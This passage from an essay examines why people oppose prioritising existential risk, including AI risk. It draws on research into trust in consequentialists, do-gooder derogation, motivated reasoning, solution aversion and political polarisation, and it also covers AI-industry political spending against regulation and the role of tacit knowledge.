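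This kind of opposition would be unusually easy to overcome, since publishing an honest survey of the department might be enough. But Tom's silence is a mistake only if all his colleagues matter equally to him. If the 20% who disapprove include the person who decides on his promotion, he may be right to keep quiet, and the survey will not help him.

Ordinary opinion polls can't show whether pluralistic ignorance about existential risk is common, because they record what people think but not what they believe others think. Since worry about AI is widespread, many worried people may underestimate how many others share their concern. They may also know how common the worry is and just have other things to talk about.

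### Looking warm

People who find extinction a reasonable topic may still dislike how supporters reason about it. Comparing causes by lives saved per dollar can seem cold. In the Edge conversation, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said, "If I take a consequentialist position, it means that you can't trust me". A consequentialist judges acts by their results, and so might decide that breaking a promise to you would do more good than keeping it.

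Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people trust consequentialists less. Participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They then saw other people's answers. One would push the stranger because it is better to save five lives than one, and another would refuse because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. In most of the studies, participants then played a trust game. They received a small sum, up to 30 cents in one study, and could send any part of it to the other person. The experimenter multiplied whatever they sent, and the other person decided how much to give back, so it made sense to send a lot only to someone they trusted.

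The researchers also varied the dilemma. In one version, a trapdoor drops the stranger onto the track, so nobody has to push him. In another, a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In the last, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death, and the commander can spare him only by killing him.

| Dilemma | Sent to a person who refused to kill | Sent to a person who would kill |
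|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 53% | 59% |
| Trapped soldier | 51% | 64% |

*Average share of the available money that participants sent. The difference in the switch version could be chance (p = 0.06).*

Liking people who agree with you doesn't explain the footbridge results, because the minority of participants who would have pushed the stranger didn't prefer partners who agreed with them. In the hypothetical game, they even expected more money back from a partner who refused to push than from one who would.

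People also don't simply trust anyone who sticks to a rule against killing, since they trusted the commander's mercy more. Everett and colleagues conclude that people look for partners who respect others and don't use them merely as a means. The trust gap appears in the footbridge case, where the stranger's body is used to stop the trolley, but disappears in the switch case, where the one worker dies as a side effect. A larger repeat with 740 participants found the same contrast. When choosing a partner, 70% of those who read the footbridge version preferred the person who refused, but 64% of those who read the switch version preferred the person who would divert the trolley.

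The main finding has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, a replication catalogue entry, lists a successful repeat by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, although *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) disputes how general the finding is. The bigger problem is that paying for pandemic research resembles the switch case much more than the footbridge case. Some malaria patients might die because the money went elsewhere, but nobody proposes to use them as a means of saving civilisation. On this evidence, people have little reason to distrust someone who makes that choice.

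Another reason to distrust supporters is that they care about strangers as much as about friends. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) examined this impartial helping separately, in four studies with 2,086 participants. Participants' preference against consequentialists was weaker here than in cases of sacrificial harm, and it appeared when they were choosing a friend or a spouse but not a political leader. This difference is reasonable, because you might not want to marry someone who would give your money to distant strangers but still want that person to run the health ministry.

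*Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that such judgements change what people do. Across seven studies, participants thought that donors who deliberated about cost-effectiveness were less moral, and less desirable as social partners, than donors who empathised with the people they were helping. People accurately predicted these judgements. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, people became more likely to choose causes that evoke more empathy but do less good for the money. People choosing this way would probably pass over existential risk, because most of the people it threatens are strangers, and many of them don't exist yet.

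Schubert and Caviola put less weight on this disapproval. They think that people usually view effective helping positively and merely fail to reward it. The two positions can both be right, since someone can admire the careful donor a little and the tender-hearted donor more. In *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* (2020), Burum, Nowak and Hoffman argue that the reward is missing because effectiveness is hard to see, and people learn or evolve to do the kinds of good that others can easily recognise and praise. In their five experiments, donors paid more attention to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families, which suggests that they understand it well enough. People giving praise took no account of a gift's effectiveness or even its size.

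If that is right, preventing extinction should earn very little praise, because even complete success would be invisible. But a lack of praise explains neglect much better than it explains opposition.

This explanation also fits Ruth badly. Schubert and Caviola describe a study by Berman and colleagues (2018) in which most participants thought a private donor should support cancer research, which appealed more to the emotions, over arthritis research, which evaluators had rated as more effective. But most thought the president of a medical research centre should choose the arthritis research. People expect someone in charge of other people's money to choose what is most effective. So as a trustee, Ruth would gain more from a good cost-effectiveness argument than from a show of feeling, and the same is presumably true of ministers and foundation officers. The wish to look warm better explains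 what people say to their friends.

Supporters may not be able to fix the problem by explaining how much they care. *How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* (2026) reports seven studies in which 1,690 participants judged imaginary donors who made identical gifts. When donors explained their own motives, participants thought less of those who spoke of generosity than of those who spoke of justice, and suspected them more of wanting to improve their reputation. A speaker who says "I just want to save everyone" may face the same suspicion. Admitting that the choice is painful might work better. Everett and colleagues found that 292 participants judged a person who would push the stranger less harshly if that person called the decision very difficult, but the admission had no clear effect on how much money participants sent.

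### Putting down do-gooders

Sometimes people dislike altruists because they expect the altruists to look down on them. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, studied this with vegetarians, who annoy some meat-eaters even when they say nothing. They asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half (47%) gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying".

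The students themselves rated vegetarians slightly more moral than other people, by 0.32 points. They expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points, about nine times as large. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative the student's words about vegetarians (a correlation of −0.52). The causation could run in either direction, since someone who already dislikes vegetarians may assume they are smug.

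Minson and Monin ran an experiment with 255 more meat-eaters. Half thought about how vegetarians would judge their morality and then rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. The other half gave their ratings first. Thinking about the judgement made the ratings more negative, from 3.62 to 3.79 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are worse. The shift was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but it took only four questions and no new information about vegetarians to produce.

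The same students also said how they felt about eating meat. Those who had first thought about vegetarians' disapproval were harsher about vegetarians but, if anything, slightly less keen on meat (4.92 against 5.15, a difference that could be chance). People can apparently disparage a group while moving slightly towards its view. If people react the same way to those who prioritise existential risk, resentment would explain insults about them better than it explains votes against their grants.

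It is also unclear who would feel reproached. A vegetarian at dinner implies that everyone eating steak is doing something wrong, but someone who studies asteroid impacts implies nothing like that about their neighbours. A supporter of work on existential risk is more like the vegetarian when she gives away a tenth of her income in front of colleagues who give nothing, or tells AI developers that their work could kill everyone. Ruth, who has spent years working on malaria, might reasonably hear a speech about the overwhelming importance of the future as a criticism of how she has used her time.

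The way a supporter argues may affect how others respond. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who gave reasons of moral principle than from one who appealed to consequences, and liked the principled vegan less. But the footbridge experiments suggest that people trust principled speakers more. An appeal to duty could therefore make a supporter of existential risk work seem both more trustworthy and more accusing.

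### Showing loyalty to a group

Some beliefs signal loyalty to a group, and a person can lose friends for having the wrong opinion about climate change, for example. The law professor Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for weighing evidence in a way that protects such beliefs. This is motivated reasoning as well as signalling, because people who express a belief out of loyalty for long enough usually come to hold it.

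In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table of results. Some saw a table about whether a skin cream helped a rash, while others saw the same numbers presented as results on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The correct answer required comparing proportions, because the raw counts suggested the wrong answer. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question. On gun control, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the more numerate, perhaps because the more numerate used their skill mainly to escape conclusions they disliked. Attempts to replicate the finding about numeracy have had mixed results, so it is less certain than the general finding that people's politics bias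 their reasoning.

In 2023, YouGov found that conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI causing human extinction (45% against 42%), so this worry did not signal which political side someone was on. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and stands at 44% among conservatives, so liberals are now more worried by 17 points.

Being unconcerned is still a weak signal of loyalty to conservatives, and anyone who wants to show that loyalty has much better ways to do it. In a room with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, if you guessed that an unconcerned person was conservative, you would be right 59% of the time. In 2023, you would have been right 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

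Other surveys suggest that the split is real but depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. The parties were closer in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, where 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end humanity. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning, found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. That study covered 16 different worries, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems, so a split over extinction alone could easily have disappeared in the total. The split may also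 have opened after the data was collected.

New evidence about AI can't fully explain why liberals became more worried and conservatives didn't. AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and if everyone had seen the same developments and interpreted them the same way, conservatives should have become more worried too. Liberals may have taken their cue from politicians and commentators they like, or come to associate AI with executives they dislike.

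But groups can also come to disagree without any loyalty to their side, if they trust different people. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both think there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then a group of scientists issues a warning. The liberal thinks scientists are four times as likely to issue one if the danger is real, so her odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. The conservative thinks these scientists would issue the warning either way, so he stays at 10%. Each has reasoned correctly from what they believe about scientists. Their political groups may have taught them whom to trust, though, in which case the groups influenced their conclusions before the warning was issued.

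Some of the split could also come from experience with AI, if liberals took it up faster than conservatives. In an earlier YouGov poll, 37% of people who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. Frequent users probably also differ in age and education, so the comparison doesn't show that using AI causes the worry. The groups may have changed as well, because some people who called themselves liberal in 2026 would not have in 2023.

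The timing makes it hard to explain conservative opposition as loyalty. Conservatives were about as unconcerned in 2023, when there was no party line to follow, as they were in 2026. Group cues are needed to explain their present view only if they would otherwise have become more worried, as liberals did. That may well be the case, but on the face of it, the new concern among liberals is what needs explaining.

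### Which audience?

About three in four Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, which makes it hard to argue that opponents are trying to look normal. People who wanted to impress the general public would be expected to agree that the risk is serious. Those who say they are unconcerned must either be trying to impress someone else or not be signalling at all.

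One possible reply is that many people worry about extinction but few make it a priority, as The Argument's survey found. A person could therefore fit in by saying that extinction is frightening, but would stand out by saying that it should come before the cost of living. Signalling would then explain why so many worried people still rank the subject low. But people who have trouble paying the rent would give the same answers for that reason alone, without any signalling.

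Looking at smaller audiences is more promising. Ruth's audience is her sceptical doctors, whatever the rest of the country thinks. An economist may depend on referees who distrust long-range forecasts, and an engineer at an AI company has lunch with people whose work a slowdown would stop. Each has something to gain from opposing the priority in front of these people, though they might say something different at home. Ruth would be showing that she is practical, the economist would be showing rigour, and the engineer would be showing loyalty to colleagues.

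To explain Ruth's vote as signalling, one has to identify her audience from facts about her life, such as who reappoints the trustees and whom she sees at weekends, before looking at how she voted. Otherwise one can explain either vote, citing the doctors if she opposed the grant and the worried public if she supported it. Nobody identified an audience in this way for the acquaintances whose opposition puzzled multifoliaterose in 2011, so signalling is only a guess in their case.

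## Is opposition motivated by interest, fear or dislike of the remedies?

Ruth's budget, or her dread of the subject, could bias her against the pandemic grant even if her vote were secret. Similar motives could have biased multifoliaterose's acquaintances, regardless of whom they were trying to impress. But anyone claiming motivated reasoning needs to identify a motive and give some evidence that it changed the person's beliefs.

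### How a wish can affect a belief

The psychologist Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two kinds of goal that people can have when they think about a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to use the memories and rules of reasoning they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and tend to use the memories and rules most likely to produce it.

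Kunda argues that people with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and adopt the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that they might have made an equally good case for the opposite view. When Ruth reads the proposal, she might remember three research grants that came to nothing and forget two that succeeded. The three failures really happened, so her case looks sound to her.

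Several experiments suggest that a motive can shift a belief without overturning it. In one, researchers led extraverts and introverts to think that either extraversion or introversion was beneficial. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the beneficial trait, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In another, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a control group, but they still opposed it. The shift could be larger for existential risk, where thin evidence and expert disagreement make it easy to find a plausible case for almost any estimate.

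Motivated reasoning is different from lying. An AI executive who privately thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster and tells a journalist there is none is lying. If motivated reasoning has lowered his own estimate to 5%, he would write 5% in his diary too. Signalling can be sincere or insincere, but what people say when they signal depends on who is listening.

Surveys can confuse these motives with beliefs. Prior, Sood and Khanna concluded that many American partisans treat factual questions about the economy as questions of opinion unless motivated to do otherwise, so their answers mix what they know with what they would like to be true. Similarly, a person who tells a pollster that AI poses no danger may privately believe something less comfortable.

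According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s pointed out that one could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without any motive, because the convenient conclusion might have looked more plausible given what the person already believed. For years Ruth has watched mosquito nets save lives, so she would probably expect them to do more good than a speculative research project even if she had no budget to protect.

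Kunda's answer relies partly on experiments in which people freely say something they disbelieve, then shift their opinion towards what they said. They shift only if they feel uneasy and can't attribute the unease to something else, which is hard to explain if they are only drawing inferences. This is good evidence that motives affect beliefs in general, but it doesn't show whether a motive affected Ruth's.

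### A simple model

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe that the evidence supports, and *q* the probability that a person actually believes. Suppose that believing *q* causes discomfort of *D* times *q*, and that holding a mistaken belief costs the person *k*(*q* − *p*)². The total cost is

Dq + k(q − p)².

Lowering *q* reduces the discomfort. Because the error is squared, a small mistake costs very little and a large one costs a lot. The total is lowest at the point where a little more comfort would cost exactly as much in extra error, which is where *D* = 2*k*(*p* − *q*). Rearranging gives

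q = p − D/(2k),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.20 and *D* is 1. The person believes 0.10 if *k* is 5 and 0.19 if *k* is 50. A higher *k* also reduces the incentive to distort the evidence. When *k* is 5, believing 0.10 instead of 0.20 lowers the total cost from 0.20 to 0.15. When *k* is 50, the lowest possible total cost is 0.195, so finding a plausible case for the lower probability would hardly be worth the effort.

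The cost of error, *k*, is how much a false belief harms the person who holds it, mostly through the bad decisions it leads to. A pilot who is wrong about how much fuel is left has a high *k*, because the mistake may be fatal. A voter who is wrong about AI has a low *k* because, as Bryan Caplan argued about voters in general, one person's opinion hardly ever changes the outcome. The voter's *k* stays low even if millions of people make the same mistake and the result is terrible for the world.

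Powerful people might see the danger more clearly because their mistakes matter more, but they may also have more to lose by believing in it. If the founder of an AI company has a *k* of 50 and a *D* of 10, the formula gives 0.10, the same as for the voter with little at stake and no influence, because the result depends only on the ratio of *D* to *k*.

In the model, if new evidence raises *p* from 0.20 to 0.40, the voter's belief rises by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.30. Real people with a directional goal probably also look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, so the model overstates how much they respond to it.

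A bigger practical difficulty is that an observer can detect the bias only by comparing *q* with *p*, and people disagree about *p* for existential risks. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may be saying so out of fear when they should say 20%, or may have calmly read the evidence differently. Experiments can get around this by randomly varying people's motives while keeping the evidence the same.

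### Disliking the remedies

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedies. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) examines this in the case of climate change. In one of its four studies, participants read a global warming forecast from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Some also read a proposal for taxes or government regulation, and others a proposal for new technology promoted through the free market.

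IFLScience, a science news site, reports that 22% of Republicans accepted a forecast of global warming when the proposed remedy was regulation or taxation, and 55% did when it was free-market technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. A column in the Bangor Daily News (2014) reports a wider gap, 17% to 64%. Both gaps are large, given that the change in remedy has no bearing on how much the planet will warm. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Troy Campbell told Duke Today (2014).

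Liberals did something similar on crime. Campbell and Kay found that supporters of gun control became more sceptical about the problem of violent intruders when the proposed remedy went against their views on guns. According to the Bangor Daily News column, another study looked only at Republicans and found that those with unusually strong free-market commitments were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings about the health effects of air pollution when the remedy suited those commitments.

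These results don't fully settle the old objection that Kunda described. A reader who sees a call for a carbon tax may infer that an environmental campaigner wrote the text, and so trust its figures less. That would be an ordinary and possibly sensible judgement about a source. Other readers may have rejected the forecast to express their opposition to the tax, whatever they actually believed about warming.

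Solution aversion about existential risk is easy to imagine. Suppose that Martin, a libertarian, hears that preventing an AI catastrophe would require an international agency with the power to inspect every large data centre. He dislikes the agency so much that he looks for reasons to think AI is harmless, and his estimate of the risk falls from 5% to 1%.

But Martin might also keep his estimate at 5% and oppose the agency because he thinks it would have a 10% chance of becoming a permanent world dictatorship. That is an ordinary reason to oppose it, and the dictatorship he fears is itself an existential risk. Disliking a remedy counts as bias only if it changes what someone believes about the problem. Asking Martin for his probability separately from his view of the policy can help distinguish the two cases.

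Solution aversion probably explains little of the public's opposition if the remedy is moderate regulation, because the large majority who support safety standards for AI companies have no reason to deny the problem to avoid them. A complete halt might be different, since CBS News found that most Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop. A researcher could test this by giving all participants the same evidence about AI, varying whether the proposed remedy is safety standards or a halt, and asking them to estimate the probability of extinction. If people gave lower estimates after reading about a halt, that would be much better evidence of solution aversion about AI than any finding about climate change.

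People can also overcome their dislike of a remedy. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, published an essay by a former sceptic of government action on climate change who had come to accept that it called for a policy response. He named two others who had changed their minds in the same way, and blamed much of the remaining resistance on unwillingness to believe something unwelcome. Three cases don't show how often this happens, but they fit Kunda's claim that strong enough evidence can force people to accept conclusions they dislike.

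### Frightening information

Fear is a more obvious motive for denying that humanity is in danger. *Apocalypse Soon* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) proposes that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. Some people then protect that belief by denying or discounting the warming.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first of two experiments, in which researchers asked 97 Berkeley undergraduates about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. The students then read a news article on global warming, which ended with apocalyptic consequences for half of them and with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions, for the other half. Students who believed strongly in a just world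 became more sceptical after reading the apocalyptic ending. The hopeful ending made students more open to believing in global warming.

Only one of the two endings offered a way out, so they differed in more than how frightening they were. Perhaps students can face a terrible prospect as long as someone tells them what to do about it. According to the blog Psych Your Mind (2013), a group of psychologists raised this possibility when they discussed the paper, citing earlier research on when frightening messages work. They also wondered whether belief in a just world goes along with conservatism, in which case politics might be the real cause. Some students may also have trusted the apocalyptic article less because they found it sensational.

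Warnings about AI don't seem to have this effect on most people. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which had over a hundred times as many participants as the one at Berkeley, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it. The average could still hide a minority who believe in a just world and became more sceptical. But advocates who stay silent about extinction for fear of a backlash are relying on weak evidence.

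People can also protect themselves by not learning about the risk. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an essay from a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, argues that people don't like to think about their own deaths and cope through denial, or by keeping the subject apart from the rest of their lives. The essay offers no measurements, and some of the obstacles it lists are not motives. For example, people doubt new predictions of the end of the world because every past one was wrong. That is an inference from evidence, though a weak one, because nobody would be around to remember a prediction that came true.

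The simple model doesn't predict that people will avoid information. Suppose Ruth thinks the risk is 20%, and a report is equally likely to move her estimate to 10% or 30%. If her discomfort is proportional to the probability, the possible relief equals the possible distress, so she has no reason to avoid the report. She would avoid it if her discomfort rose faster than the probability. For example, if her discomfort were 5 times the square of the probability, it would be 0.20 now and either 0.05 or 0.45 after reading, for an average of 0.25. So the theory explains avoidance only if bad news adds more discomfort than good news removes, which is plausible for news about one's children but less obviously true of a small change in a remote risk.

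Avoidance also explains silence better than it explains opposition. Someone who can't bear to think about existential risk will usually change the subject, and is unlikely to write an article arguing that it deserves no funding. Ruth can't change the subject because she must vote, and voting no may be the quickest way for a trustee who wants to stop thinking about pandemics to get to the next item.

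### Money, careers and a life's work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has described a motive of this kind in himself. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he asked why he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, had not thought about the danger earlier. He said it is very hard for a person's ego to accept that decades of their work might be very dangerous to humanity. He added, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it", and thought the same was probably true of others.

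Bengio gains nothing obvious by admitting this, so his admission deserves more weight than a supporter's guess about why an opponent disagrees. But he now considers his earlier view mistaken, and people who change their minds may be too ready to blame their old opinions on bias. His earlier lack of concern also had an ordinary reason, since AI systems were much weaker for most of his career and a sensible person could think the danger was far away.

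Both explanations may be right. If his motive took 0.10 off whatever probability the evidence supported, he would have put the risk at zero when the evidence supported only 0.05, and had no reason to think about it. When better systems raised the supported figure to 0.20, he would have believed 0.10 and started to worry. The evidence would have changed his mind even though his motive was as strong as before.

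Career pressure can also silence people without changing what they believe. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, whom PauseAI also quotes, said, "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". He was describing researchers who hid their worry, so their colleagues would have seen less concern than there was, as with Tom, the civil servant. Some of them may later have stopped worrying because it was more comfortable to believe what they appeared to believe, but Clune's remark is not evidence of that.

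Comparing the views of people who work on AI with those of people who don't can be a misleading test for financial bias, because beliefs also affect which jobs people take. In a group of 100 engineers, half might think advanced AI is very dangerous. If 40% of the unworried engineers and 10% of the worried ones went to work for AI companies, the companies would employ 20 unworried engineers and 5 worried ones. Four-fifths of those hired would be unworried, although nobody had changed their mind. A fairer test would be to ask the same engineers for their estimates of the danger before they joined and again a few years later, when they owned shares.

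People with an interest in a decision can also be better informed about it. Ruth benefits from the malaria programme's budget, but she also knows how many children would go without nets if the board cut it, and the trustee who proposed the grant may not. The board would be foolish to ignore her figures because of her job. It could ask someone with no stake in either programme to check them.

### Paid campaigns against AI rules

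Private bias and organised opposition need separate evidence. People don't notice when a motive shapes their reasoning, but those who run a campaign choose their message and targets deliberately, and may or may not believe what they say.

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued that scepticism about superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than people) was mostly honest intellectual debate at the time. But he thought large companies might acquire a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation, as companies had done over tobacco and global warming. He expected such a campaign to work well because the subject is so uncertain and there are already plenty of sincere sceptics to quote.

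A large campaign against AI regulation began in August 2025. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that a new group, Leading the Future, had $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. It is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants a single set of federal rules that would override stricter state laws.

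Leading the Future's filings show less money than its announcements. In its report to the Federal Election Commission for 15 August to 31 December 2025, Leading the Future (2026) listed $50.3 million received, $11.0 million paid out and $39.3 million left. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project tracking political spending by technology companies, lists only $80.8 million in disclosed contributions. Some of the difference may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, and some may have been pledges.

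Four people gave about $75 million of the disclosed money. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. These donors have obvious financial interests in AI, but the AI industry was divided. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has large backing from the AI company Anthropic.

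This makes some published totals easy to misread. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections, but that includes Anthropic's giving. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, also counting both sides. Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's own share at $37.6 million.

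The network's largest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8 million against him. Using official records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that spending for and against Bores came to $21.3 million, over two-fifths of everything the two networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the network spent about $5 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Chow (2026) reached much the same conclusion after the election in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

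So Baum was right that the industry would pay for organised opposition to regulation, but on this evidence he overestimated how well it would work. The campaign also differed from what he had described. The advertisements quoted in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) did not argue that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter could see either advertisement without learning that it had anything to do with AI.

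The spending shows that the donors wanted friendlier legislators. Financial interest alone could explain this. OpenAI is worth close to $1 trillion, so if strict rules lowered its value by even 1%, its owners would lose about $10 billion, more than a hundred times what the network disclosed. But a donor who sincerely thought the rules would delay medical discoveries might give the same amount.

The donations are even less informative about what the donors think about the risk of extinction. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports the industry's stated complaint that a patchwork of state rules could slow development. Someone could believe that AI might kill everyone and still prefer one national law to fifty state ones. Many of the state rules the network opposes concern issues like consumer protection and liability, which have little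 to do with extinction.

The campaign can't explain why ordinary people objected to the CAIS statement in 2023, because the campaign began two years later. There is also little sign that it has reassured the public since. After the network had been running for a year, Quinnipiac still found that about three in four Americans were worried about human survival. Advertisements about party loyalty are unlikely to have lowered that figure much.

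The spending is more likely to have its influence through legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A state senator who watched the network spend $8 million against Bores might drop her own safety bill and tell reporters that the subject needs more study. She would appear to oppose prioritising the risk, even though her estimate of it had not changed.

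## Do opponents know something they cannot put into words?

Ruth has read grant proposals for twenty years, and something she can't name bothers her about a pandemic proposal. The feeling may come from her budget or her dread of the subject, but she may also have noticed a real flaw. In 2011, multifoliaterose considered whether acquaintances who opposed a focus on existential risk might also know something they couldn't put into words. If opponents do have such knowledge, a supporter could be wrong even after winning every argument with them.

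### Knowing more than one can say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can find a friend's face in a crowd of a thousand, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. We can be sure they have this knowledge because we can easily check whether they found the right person.

The economist Friedrich Hayek was more interested in knowledge that is scattered among many people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he described a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper could tell you which ships have room, but a government planner wouldn't think to ask. This is private information, evidence that one side of a disagreement has and the other lacks, whether or not anyone could state it. Ruth has some too, such as her memory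 of how earlier grants turned out.

A custom can also contain knowledge that none of its followers have. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. A clever newcomer who asked the reason for each step might get no good answer, skip the steps that seemed pointless, and slowly poison the family.

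Opponents of prioritising existential risk might have learned in a similar way that long arguments about the future usually fail. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a plausible argument that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but he was badly wrong. Someone who has lived through several failed predictions like that may distrust the next one without remembering any particular one.

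Opponents might also have learned that people who call for sacrifice for a grand cause are often exploiting their followers. One participant in an online discussion of moral arguments said that if a stranger tells you to give away half your money, you might correctly infer that he doesn't care about your interests, even if he is an Oxford academic. This is a good reason to be careful with your money. But it is more a reason to doubt the person asking than the danger he describes, and it hardly applies to voting for a government programme that would cost each taxpayer a few dollars.

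Finally, they might know that institutions tend to respond in time. In the Mercatus Center's podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the host, David Beckworth, discussed an essay that predicted economic collapse as AI replaced office workers. He found it far-fetched because he expected public unrest to force Congress to act well before then. His view has some historical support. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only two years after scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica.

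But institutions often respond only after something has gone wrong. The United States tightened its rules for testing drugs in 1962, after thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in other countries. A government can learn from a disaster only if it survives. So even a well-founded general faith in institutions is much better evidence that they will handle mass unemployment than that they will prevent extinction.

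### Refusing to be convinced

In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other crackpots, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history at all, and went back to believing the professors.

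He thinks this is what probability theory recommends. If false arguments sound as good to you as true ones, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and you should stick with your prior, the probability you gave the claim before you heard the argument. Suppose a layman finds 60% of true arguments and 50% of false ones convincing. A convincing argument should then multiply his odds by 1.2, moving him from 1% to about 1.2%. A specialist who is convinced by 60% of true arguments but only 3% of false ones should multiply her odds by 20, moving from 1% to about 17%. Both can therefore be right to react very differently to the same argument, even if they find it equally persuasive.

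According to Alexander, most people should behave like the layman nearly all the time, because otherwise any politician or con man could talk them into anything. So a person who listens to the case for prioritizing existential risk, can't find a mistake in it, and still refuses to change her mind may be following a sensible rule. If someone pressed her for a reason, she would probably give a poor one, because "I don't trust myself to judge this" is embarrassing to say.

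The rule protects people from bad ideas only if their sense of what sounds weird is reasonably good. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He also admits that only people who lack this defence can discover that something everybody believes is false. Following the rule also means that Ruth keeps her prior, whatever it is. If she already thought that a pandemic could end civilisation, ignoring the proposal's arguments would leave her as worried as before.

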